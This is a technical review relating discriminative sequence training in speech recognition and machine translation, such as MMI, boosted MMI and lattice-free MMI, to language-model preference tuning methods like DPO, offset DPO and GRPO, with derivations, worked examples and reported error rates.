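# Lessons for preference tuning from discriminative sequence training in speech recognition and machine translation

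## From likelihood training to comparing whole outputs

Discriminative sequence training is a family of methods for training systems that output sequences, such as transcripts or translations. These methods score whole outputs and favour the right one over its competitors, the other outputs the system could have produced. Speech researchers introduced them in the 1980s, and translation researchers took up related methods in the early 2000s. Before adopting these methods, both fields relied on likelihood training, which fits a model by maximising the probability of the data or of the reference outputs.

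Developers of large language models now make a similar change of objective. They first train a model to predict text, then adjust it using comparisons between outputs or a reward learned from such comparisons, a step called preference tuning. Speech and translation researchers had already encountered unstable training, overfitting to the metric, and harmful negative examples, and had found partial remedies. Whether their findings apply to preference tuning depends on how closely the methods match. Some of the parallels appear in published papers, some follow from the algebra, and some are only analogies.

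### How recognisers and translation systems choose an output

A classical speech recogniser cuts a recording into short frames and turns each frame into a vector of numbers. Woodland and Povey, in *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition*, computed 39 numbers every 10 milliseconds. Given the whole sequence of vectors $X$, the recogniser searches for the word sequence $W$ with the best combined score:

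$$\hat W = \arg\max_W \big[\log p(X \mid W) + s \log P(W)\big]$$

The acoustic model supplies $p(X \mid W)$, the probability of the sounds given the words. For decades the acoustic model was a hidden Markov model (HMM), in which each speech sound corresponds to a few hidden states. The model moves from state to state over time, and each state generates vectors from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The language model supplies $P(W)$, the probability of the words, usually estimated from counts of short word sequences in text. The factor $s$ gives the language model extra weight. In theory $s$ should be 1, but HMMs underestimate the probability of real acoustic sequences, and engineers adjust $s$ to correct for this.

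Likelihood training of the acoustic model maximises

$$F_{\mathrm{ML}}(\lambda) = \sum_{u=1}^{U} \log p_\lambda(X_u \mid W_u)$$

where $u$ numbers the $U$ training utterances, $X_u$ is a recording, $W_u$ is its correct transcript and $\lambda$ stands for the model's parameters. Bell (2021), in *Sequence discriminative training*, gives the resulting update for the mean of a Gaussian. It is an average of the training frames, each weighted by the probability that this Gaussian generated it. Only the correct transcript enters the calculation.

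The statistical translation systems of the 2000s had more parts. They split the source sentence $x$ into phrases, looked up translations for each phrase, and searched for the candidate translation $y$ with the highest weighted sum

$$\mathrm{score}(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, h_m(x,y)$$

Each $h_m$ is one of $M$ component scores and $w_m$ is its weight. The components included phrase translation probabilities, a language model for the target language, a reordering model and a per-word penalty that influenced the length of the output. Likelihood training here was largely counting, since developers used the relative frequency of a phrase pair in translated text as its probability. Counting did not provide the weights, so developers needed another criterion to set them.

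A neural translation model puts a single network in place of the components. As in *Mending the Holes* (2026), the probability of a translation is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the translation's $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words). Each factor depends on the source sentence and all earlier tokens. Likelihood training minimises the negative logarithm of this product, called cross-entropy, over the reference translations. A chatbot's language model has the same form, with the prompt as $x$ and the answer as $y$.

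### Word error rate and BLEU

Speech researchers judge a recogniser by its word error rate (WER). They align the output with the reference transcript using as few edits as possible and compute

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. Suppose the reference is "please call me back before noon" and the recogniser outputs "please do call him back noon". It has inserted "do", substituted "him" for "me" and deleted "before". Three errors against six reference words make a WER of 50%.

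Translation is harder to score, because a sentence has many good translations. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a metric in 2002 that they modelled explicitly on WER. BLEU measures how many word sequences of length one to four a translation shares with one or more human references:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\Big), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

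The precision $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in a reference. A repeated sequence counts only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, so a candidate made of seven copies of "the" has $p_1 = 2/7$ against the reference "the cat is on the mat". $BP$ is the brevity penalty, $c$ is the length of the candidate text and $r$ is the length of the reference text.

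If the reference is "the cat is sitting on the mat" and the candidate is "the cat is sitting on mat", the four precisions are 6/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 0.4 and their geometric mean is 0.795. The candidate has six words and the reference has seven, so the brevity penalty is $e^{1-7/6} = 0.846$ and BLEU is 0.67. Papineni and colleagues instead pooled the counts and lengths over a whole test corpus. They warned that scores for individual sentences often differ from human judgement, which matters when training on one sentence at a time.

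Both metrics count discrete matches. A small change in a model's parameters usually leaves the chosen output and its score unchanged, but sometimes the output changes and the score jumps. Neither metric therefore has a useful gradient, so ordinary gradient training cannot minimise it directly.

### Why researchers left likelihood

In theory, likelihood training is guaranteed to find the best parameters if there is enough data and the true source of the data belongs to the family of models being fitted. Speech does not meet the second condition, because an HMM treats successive frames as independent once the hidden state is known, and Bell notes that real frames are not. Peter Brown, one of the inventors of the first alternative to likelihood training for speech, wrote in 1987 that it "does not derive its raison d'etre from an implicit assumption of model correctness". When the model is wrong,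 the parameters that describe the data well may differ from those that separate right from wrong transcripts.

Recognition also depends on how the correct transcript scores relative to its competitors, which the likelihood objective does not measure. Suppose the correct transcript has a log score of −100 and its closest competitor −104, and an update raises the first to −95 and the second to −93. The likelihood of the training data has gone up, but the recogniser now outputs the wrong transcript. Woodland and Povey gave the objective's omission of competing word strings as a main reason for discriminative training.

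The argument is weaker for neural networks. When a network assigns probabilities directly to outputs, those probabilities sum to one, so raising the reference's probability lowers the combined probability of its competitors. Bell therefore classes cross-entropy training of speech networks as already discriminative, though only frame by frame and not over whole word sequences. Even with training over whole sequences, a competitor can overtake the reference. For example, the reference's probability may rise from 0.30 to 0.35 while one competitor's rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and the combined probability of the rest falls.

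The mismatch between loss and metric remains whatever model is used. The likelihood objective has no term that distinguishes a transcript with one wrong word from a transcript with ten, even though the second has ten times the WER. Povey and Woodland addressed this in *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training* with objectives that are smooth approximations of the error rate.

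### The line of development since 1986

*Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1986) proposed maximum mutual information (MMI) training, which maximises the posterior probability of the correct transcript among all competitors. For more than a decade, MMI succeeded mainly on small-vocabulary tasks, where competitors are few. Povey and Woodland recalled a general belief that discriminative training would not lower word error rate on the hardest large-vocabulary tasks. In those tasks, the language model allows far too many competing word sequences to list, and improvements on training data carried over poorly to new speech.

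Lattices, compact graphs that store many competing transcripts of one utterance, made the computation practical. Around 2000, Woodland and Povey used them to train on up to 265 hours of telephone conversation, which they believed was the largest application of discriminative training to speech at the time. In 2002 they introduced the minimum phone error criterion (MPE), which counts errors in speech sounds.

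In translation, Franz Josef Och and Hermann Ney tuned the component weights $w_m$ with the MMI criterion in 2002. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) tuned them for the evaluation metric instead, and this became standard practice. This changed only how the weights were set, and the phrase probabilities still came from relative frequencies.

Speech engineers first trained their neural networks with cross-entropy and then continued with a sequence objective. Lattice-free MMI, which Bell dates to 2016, removed the need for stored lattices and for the initial cross-entropy stage. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers also trained whole neural translation models and recognisers to minimise their expected error. In translation, this was called minimum risk training (MRT).

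The methods that now dominate came from work on language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Yang, Chen et al., 2023) applied DPO to translation, using pairs ranked by an automatic metric. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model samples several outputs and learns from their relative rewards.

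Researchers began applying GRPO to speech recognition in 2025. Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues used it in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (2025) because they found next-token prediction limited in accuracy and prone to hallucination. The most recent work, such as *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), extends it to languages with little transcribed speech.

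Translation teams have moved the same way, but with very different rewards. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) uses a language model to grade accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) combines several metrics, most of which need no reference translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) returns to word and character overlap, averaging BLEU with a character-based score. *Index-Translate* (2026) applies GRPO after supervised training, the usual order in this work.

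### Preference tuning

Preference tuning starts from a trained language model $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a policy. In the classical procedure, people compare two answers to the same prompt $x$ and mark one as preferred, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. Developers then fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that gives each answer a single number. The fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Training minimises

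$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset of comparisons $\mathcal{D}$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards correspond to a preference probability of 50%, a difference of 1 to about 73%. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

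The policy then learns to produce answers with high reward, under a penalty for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

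$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets its price. Rafailov and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers. The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

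in which $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reference policy is thus reweighted by reward, and $\beta$ controls how sharply. With $\beta = 0.5$, an advantage of 1 in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^2$, about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. DPO avoids this by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. In the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, yields

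$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The log-ratio $\Delta_\theta(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer relative to the reference policy. At the start, the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers are both 0, and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly, relative to the reference policy, have the largest influence on the update. In *Lecture 6* of a course on learning from human feedback, Lambert points out two practical advantages of this method. It needs no separate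 reward model, and the policy need not generate anything during training because the pairs are fixed in advance.

GRPO does generate during training. For each prompt the current policy samples a group of $G$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an output is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

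where std is the standard deviation. If one output in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct output has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. The group average makes that network unnecessary. If all outputs earn the same reward, the numerators are zero and the group teaches the policy nothing; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator so that the formula still works.

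The full objective, in the form used for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)$ is the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the version of the policy that sampled it. The clip function keeps this ratio within $\varepsilon$ of 1, so there is no further gain once the output's probability has moved that far in the favoured direction. The term $D_i = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - 1$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy, and $\beta$ is again its weight. Many implementations compute the ratio for each token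 and average over the output, using the same advantage for every token.

The reward in GRPO need not come from human preferences. DeepSeek's researchers used fixed rules for mathematics and code, such as checking whether the final answer is correct, and learned reward models for general requests. In speech recognition, the reward can be one minus the WER. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) uses this reward and remarks that GRPO then becomes similar to minimum word error rate training, a method that speech researchers already used widely.

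## Raising the correct output against its competitors

### The MMI criterion

MMI training adds a division to the likelihood objective. It divides the score of the correct transcript by the summed scores of all the transcripts that the recogniser could have produced:

$$F_{\mathrm{MMI}}(\lambda) = \sum_{u=1}^{U} \log \frac{p_\lambda(X_u \mid W_u)^{\kappa}\, P(W_u)}{\sum_{W} p_\lambda(X_u \mid W)^{\kappa}\, P(W)}$$

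Here $\kappa$ scales the acoustic scores. The language model stays fixed, so with $\kappa = 1$ the logarithm of the numerator is the likelihood objective plus a constant. The denominator includes the correct transcript and its competitors, so the fraction is the posterior probability of the correct transcript. Training can raise this probability by making the correct transcript fit the sounds better or the competitors fit them worse.

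The scale $\kappa$ is usually the inverse of the factor $s$ by which the recogniser multiplies language model scores. When the recogniser picks a single best transcript, scaling the acoustic scores down has the same effect as scaling the language model scores up. The two differ in a sum over transcripts. Suppose the language model gives two transcripts equal probability and their acoustic log scores differ by 30. With $\kappa = 1$, the odds between them are $e^{30}$, about ten trillion to one, and the weaker transcript has almost no influence on training. With $\kappa = 1/15$, the example value in Saon and Povey (2008), *Penalty Function Maximization for Large Margin HMM Training*, the odds are $e^2$, about 7 to 1.

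In *Improved Discriminative Training Techniques for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, Povey and Woodland combined this scaling with a weaker language model, a unigram model that scores each word without its context, during training. Both measures let more competitors influence training. On one test set of read newspaper text, likelihood training gave a WER of 9.96%. MMI lowered it to 9.61% without the two measures and to 9.40% with them. On telephone conversations, MMI without the measures did not improve the most complex models. These comparisons used both measures or neither, so the results do not separate their effects.

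With both in place, four rounds of MMI on 265 hours of telephone speech reduced WER from 44.4% to 41.4% on one test set and from 45.6% to 42.2% on another. Simple models gained more than complex ones. On the newspaper task, the relative reduction was 16.3% with one Gaussian per state and 5.5% with twelve.

### Reference occupancy minus competitor occupancy

Write $z_i$ for the log score of transcript $i$, that is, $\kappa \log p_\lambda(X \mid W_i) + \log P(W_i)$. Its posterior probability is $\gamma_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If transcript $c$ is correct, the objective for this utterance is $z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its gradient is

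$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = \mathbb{1}[i = c] - \gamma_i$$

where the first term is 1 for the correct transcript and 0 for the others.

Suppose a speaker says "call me back" and the recogniser gives "call my back" a posterior of 0.5, "call me back" 0.3 and "recall my bag" 0.2. The gradients on the three log scores are then −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. They sum to zero, and the most likely competitor is pushed down most. Adding them to the scores once would change the posteriors to 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15, and the gradients would shrink. In likelihood training, the gradient on the correct transcript's acoustic log score is 1 at every step, whether or not the recogniser already gets it right.

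The same subtraction applies to each frame of the recording. The occupancy of a hidden state is the probability that the model is in that state in that frame. The reference occupancy is computed from the correct transcript alone, and the competitor occupancy from all transcripts, weighted by their posteriors. The gradient on the state's acoustic log score is the reference occupancy minus the competitor occupancy, all multiplied by $\kappa$.

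MMI changes the model only where the transcripts disagree. During the word "call", all three transcripts contain the same sounds, so both occupancies are 1 and the gradient is zero. During the vowel of "me", the correct vowel has a reference occupancy of 1 and a competitor occupancy of 0.3. Before multiplication by $\kappa$, its gradient is +0.7 and the gradient for the vowel in "my" is −0.7.

For a neural network, this difference is the error signal at the output layer. Cross-entropy training of single frames has the same form, but subtracts the network's own probability for the frame in place of the competitor occupancy. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$, the difference enters the update

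$$\hat\mu = \frac{\theta^{\mathrm{num}} - \theta^{\mathrm{den}} + D\mu}{\gamma^{\mathrm{num}} - \gamma^{\mathrm{den}} + D}$$

in which $\gamma^{\mathrm{num}}$ and $\gamma^{\mathrm{den}}$ are the Gaussian's total reference and competitor occupancies, and $\theta^{\mathrm{num}}$ and $\theta^{\mathrm{den}}$ are the sums of the frames with the same weights. Without the competitor terms and $D$, this is the weighted average of likelihood training. The subtraction moves the mean away from frames that the competitors assign to this Gaussian. It can also bring the divisor close to zero or below it, and the constant $D$ prevents this by holding the mean near its old value. As Povey and Woodland explain, a large $D$ makes training slow but stable, while a small one can let the objective fall.

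### Boosted MMI

In MMI, a competitor's weight does not depend on how many errors it contains. Povey, Kanevsky and colleagues (2008), in *Boosted MMI for model and feature-space discriminative training*, changed this by raising the weight of competitors with more errors:

$$F_{\mathrm{bMMI}}(\lambda) = \sum_{u=1}^{U} \log \frac{p_\lambda(X_u \mid W_u)^{\kappa}\, P(W_u)}{\sum_{W} p_\lambda(X_u \mid W)^{\kappa}\, P(W)\, e^{\,b\,E(W, W_u)}}$$

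$E(W, W_u)$ is the number of wrong speech sounds in $W$, and $b$ is a boosting factor, typically 0.5. In the example, "call my back" has one wrong sound, and "recall my bag" has four: two insertions, the vowel of "my" and the final "g".

| Transcript | Errors | Posterior | MMI gradient | Boosted posterior | Boosted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| call my back | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
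| call me back (correct) | 0 | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.12 | +0.88 |
| recall my bag | 4 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

Boosting shifts most of the downward push from the likely near miss to the less likely but much worse transcript. Saon and Povey derived nearly the same objective from a margin. They required the log score of the correct transcript to exceed that of each competitor by at least $\rho$ times the competitor's number of errors. They replaced the hardest of these constraints with a smooth sum over all competitors, which produces the boosted denominator with $\rho$ in place of $b$. With $b = 0.5$, "call my back" should trail the correct transcript by at least 0.5 and "recall my bag" by at least 2. The margin is soft, since a competitor that comes closer than this only gains weight.

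The boosted objective cannot be used to choose $b$, because a larger $b$ always lowers it. Saon and Povey therefore added a reward for a wide margin, and the resulting objective peaked at about the same $\rho$ as recognition accuracy, near 0.2. They trained Gaussian-mixture models on 50 hours of English broadcast news and tested them on a separate set. WER was 25.3% with likelihood training, 22.2% with MMI, 21.9% with minimum phone error training and 21.2% with the margin. Povey, Kanevsky and colleagues found boosted MMI better than minimum phone error training, but "not consistently".

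The advantage of boosted MMI over MMI almost disappeared for neural networks. The textbook chapter *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* lists results for networks trained on 300 hours of telephone speech. On two test sets, word error rates were 14.2% and 14.5% with cross-entropy training, 12.9% and 13.3% with MMI, and 12.9% and 13.2% with boosted MMI.

Boosted MMI also spread beyond speech. Gimpel and Smith (2010), in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, generalised it to any task with structured outputs and any non-negative cost, under the name softmax-margin. They showed that the loss for one example splits into two parts:

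$$-\log \gamma_c \;+\; \log \sum_i \gamma_i\, e^{\,\mathrm{cost}_i}$$

The first part is the ordinary MMI loss. The second is never smaller than the expected cost $\sum_i \gamma_i\, \mathrm{cost}_i$, so a low softmax-margin loss guarantees a low expected cost. In the example, with a cost of 0.5 per error, the two parts are 1.20 and 0.96, and the expected cost is 0.65. In a test of finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, softmax-margin raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 85.46 to 85.84.

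### Lattice-free MMI

In 2016, Povey, Peddinti and colleagues trained networks with MMI from random initial weights, without the usual cross-entropy stage (*Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI*).

They replaced the lattices with a single graph, shared by all utterances, that contains every phone sequence their language model allows. To make the sum over this graph fast enough, they used a language model over phones instead of words and computed the network's output every 30 milliseconds instead of every 10. For their 300-hour telephone system, the graph had about 24,000 states and 220,000 transitions, and summing over it took less than a fifth of the training time. They also dropped the scale $\kappa$ and used the network's outputs directly as log scores.

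A Gaussian-mixture system from the older pipeline still supplied approximate timings for the correct transcript. Cross-entropy, one of three regularisers, remained as an auxiliary loss with a weight of 0.1.

The table gives the WER in per cent of models trained with cross-entropy, cross-entropy followed by sMBR, and lattice-free MMI. sMBR is a form of expected-error training that counts wrongly labelled hidden states.

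| Training data | Hours | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, then sMBR | Lattice-free MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI meetings, headset microphones | 80 | 25.1 | 23.8 | 22.4 |
| AMI meetings, one distant microphone | 80 | 50.9 | 48.9 | 46.1 |
| TED-LIUM (TED talks) | 118 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Switchboard (telephone) | 300 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 15.5 |
| Librispeech (audiobooks) | 1,000 | 4.97 | 4.56 | 4.28 |
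| Fisher and Switchboard (telephone) | 2,100 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 13.3 |

Povey and colleagues summarise the gains as relative reductions of about 11.5% against cross-entropy and 8% against sMBR. The 8% figure fits only the two telephone tasks. On the other four, the reduction against sMBR was between 1% and 6%.

Part of the gain over sMBR also came from a different network. The Switchboard sMBR result of 16.9% came from an older design, and a smaller version of that design reached 16.1% with lattice-free MMI, so the change of method accounts for 0.8 of the 1.4 points. The gain over cross-entropy was smaller with recurrent networks, where the error rate fell from 16.5% to 15.6% for one type and from 14.9% to 14.5% for a stronger one. Early tests suggested that the method was more sensitive than its predecessors to errors in the training transcripts, and for the TED talks the team first removed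 mistranscribed passages.

### The DPO loss as MMI with two outputs

DPO has the same posterior at its centre. Cut the list of transcripts down to two outputs, a preferred $y_w$ and a rejected $y_l$, with log scores $z_w$ and $z_l$. The MMI posterior of the preferred output becomes

$$\frac{e^{z_w}}{e^{z_w} + e^{z_l}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_w - z_l)}} = \sigma(z_w - z_l)$$

If the score of an output is $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, $z(y) = \beta\,\Delta_\theta(y)$, then the negative logarithm of the posterior is $-\log \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)$, which is the DPO loss for one pair. Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss differently, from a model of human choice and a penalised reward.

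Gradient steps on the DPO loss raise $z_w$ in proportion to $1 - \sigma(z_w - z_l)$ and lower $z_l$ by the same amount, just as in MMI with two transcripts. The factor $\beta$ multiplies the trainable log-probabilities, as $\kappa$ does in MMI, and a small value of either prevents one output from taking all the weight. If the log-ratios of two answers differ by 30, the odds between them are about 20 to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$ and ten trillion to one with $\beta = 1$. Speech engineers use $\kappa$ to correct for the faults of hidden Markov models, while $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

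DPO normally uses one rejected answer, but nothing in the algebra requires this. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version for a full ranking of $K$ answers. It multiplies several such posteriors, taking the best answer against all, then the second best against those that remain, and so on. If only the best answer is known, a single factor is left:

$$\frac{e^{z(y^+)}}{e^{z(y^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{z(y_i^-)}}$$

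*STAIF* (2026) uses this form, with one preferred answer $y^+$ and $n$ rejected ones $y_i^-$, to train models on complex instructions. The form is the MMI posterior over a list of $n + 1$ outputs. *Mult-DPO* (2026) extends the approach to recommender systems, where several items may be good and their order is unknown.

A short list still differs from MMI's sum over all transcripts. If a network's output probabilities sum to one, and MMI's denominator sums over every output with $\kappa = 1$ and no language model, the denominator is 1 and MMI reduces to cross-entropy. The loss then falls only if the correct output becomes more probable. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

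### Offsets in DPO

With two outputs, boosting multiplies the rejected output's weight by $e^{bE}$, where $E$ is how many more errors it contains than the preferred output. The preferred output's posterior becomes $\sigma(z_w - z_l - bE)$, so its score has to exceed the rejected output's by a margin proportional to $E$.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed a DPO loss of this form, ODPO:

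$$L_{\mathrm{ODPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big] - \delta\Big)\Big], \qquad \delta = \alpha\, f\big(\mathrm{score}(y_w) - \mathrm{score}(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset and $f$ is an increasing function. Amini and colleagues point out that the loss equals softmax-margin when the offset is not negative. Gimpel and Smith had already presented softmax-margin as a generalisation of boosted MMI, so the two published results together connect boosted MMI to DPO with an offset.

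In most of their experiments, though, $f$ was the logarithm. Unlike a margin, it is negative when the gap is below 1, which lets the preferred answer score lower than the other. At the start of training, when both log-ratios are zero, the gradient on each score has size $g/(1+g)$ for a gap of $g$. A near tie with $g = 0.01$ therefore has almost no influence, while a pair with $g = 1$ gets a gradient of 0.5, as in ordinary DPO, and a pair with $g = 2$ gets 0.67. The logarithmic offset thus mainly filters out pairs of nearly equal quality.

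This version did well on small datasets. Amini and colleagues tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and compared runs by their reward and their KL divergence from the starting model. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 preference pairs, ODPO produced 100%, 66% and 100% of the best trade-offs, the runs that no other run beat on both measures. In a second task, reducing toxicity, ODPO cut it by almost half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO hardly changed it. DPO came closer to ODPO with 10,000 pairs.

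The evidence for a true margin is weaker. When Amini and colleagues used the unscaled gap in the film review task, which matches boosted MMI, ODPO still outperformed DPO. But the unscaled gap needed a KL divergence of about 1 to reach a reward of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the logarithm. In a summarisation task, people had rated the summaries on a seven-point scale, so gaps were at least 1 and the logarithm was never negative. With GPT-4 as the judge, ODPO won between 48% and 62% of direct comparisons with DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Each win rate was measured on 100 prompts, which is too few to distinguish most of them from a tie.

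Other DPO variants subtract a constant from the score difference. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes them all as $\sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma_0)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and $\gamma_0$ is the target margin. Because the margin is constant, it is the same for a slightly worse answer as for a harmful one. In boosted MMI, this would be like giving every competitor the same number of errors.

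### A prior that multiplies and a reference that divides

Another difference is that MMI multiplies a competitor's weight by its fixed model, the language model, while DPO divides by its fixed model, the reference policy. The weight is $p_\lambda(X \mid W)^{\kappa}\, P(W)$ in MMI and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}$ in DPO.

At the first training step, the policy and the reference policy are still identical, so every answer in DPO has a weight of 1, however improbable it is. If the preferred answer has a log-probability of −50, the rejected one has −90, and the scale is 0.1, the rejected answer has a posterior of 0.5 in DPO. Without the division by the reference probability, its posterior would be 0.02 and training would barely push it down. DPO therefore initially pushes down all rejected answers equally, whereas MMI mainly pushes down competitors that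 the recogniser is likely to produce.

The other consequence concerns the solution that training approaches. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relation Between Internal Language Model and Sequence Discriminative Training*, derived it for neural transducers. These are networks that assign probabilities $P(W \mid X)$ to transcripts directly, without a separate acoustic model. If MMI raises the network's probability to the power $\kappa$ and multiplies it by a language model raised to the power $\eta$, the optimum is

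$$\hat P(W \mid X) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\Pr(W \mid X)}{P_{\mathrm{LM}}(W)^{\eta}}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

where $\Pr(W \mid X)$ is the true distribution of transcripts in the data. A factor that multiplies in the objective ends up dividing in the trained model. The DPO optimum, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ up to a constant, shows the reverse.

Suppose there are two possible outputs, the data favour the first by 60 to 40, and the fixed model (the language model in MMI, the reference policy in DPO) gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. With all scales at 1, MMI trains the network towards probabilities of 0.33 and 0.67. Multiplying these by the language model's probabilities restores the 60 to 40 ratio. DPO, trained on people who prefer the first output 60% of the time, moves the policy towards 0.82 and 0.18. This difference matches how the systems run. A recogniser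 uses its language model again at recognition time, so the network need not learn the same information, whereas a tuned chatbot runs without the reference policy and must include its contribution in the tuned policy.

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, generalised the DPO side of this comparison. They replaced the reference policy with an arbitrary prior $\zeta$, so the optimum became $\zeta$ reweighted by reward. Setting $\zeta$ to the reference policy divided by an exponential function of answer length yields R-DPO, which penalises long answers. MMI fits the same scheme if $\zeta$ is the reciprocal of a power of the language model. Some of their cases fit the scheme less strictly. For example, the prior for SimPO contains the policy being trained, but the derivation of the optimum holds the prior fixed.

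Yang and colleagues tested whether MMI has the predicted effect on real systems. A transducer trained on transcripts learns the statistics of their wording, which act as an internal language model. If engineers add an external language model at recognition time, the system counts evidence about wording twice. They can correct for this with internal language model subtraction, which estimates the internal model and subtracts its log score. If MMI already divides out a language model, subtraction should help less after MMI training.

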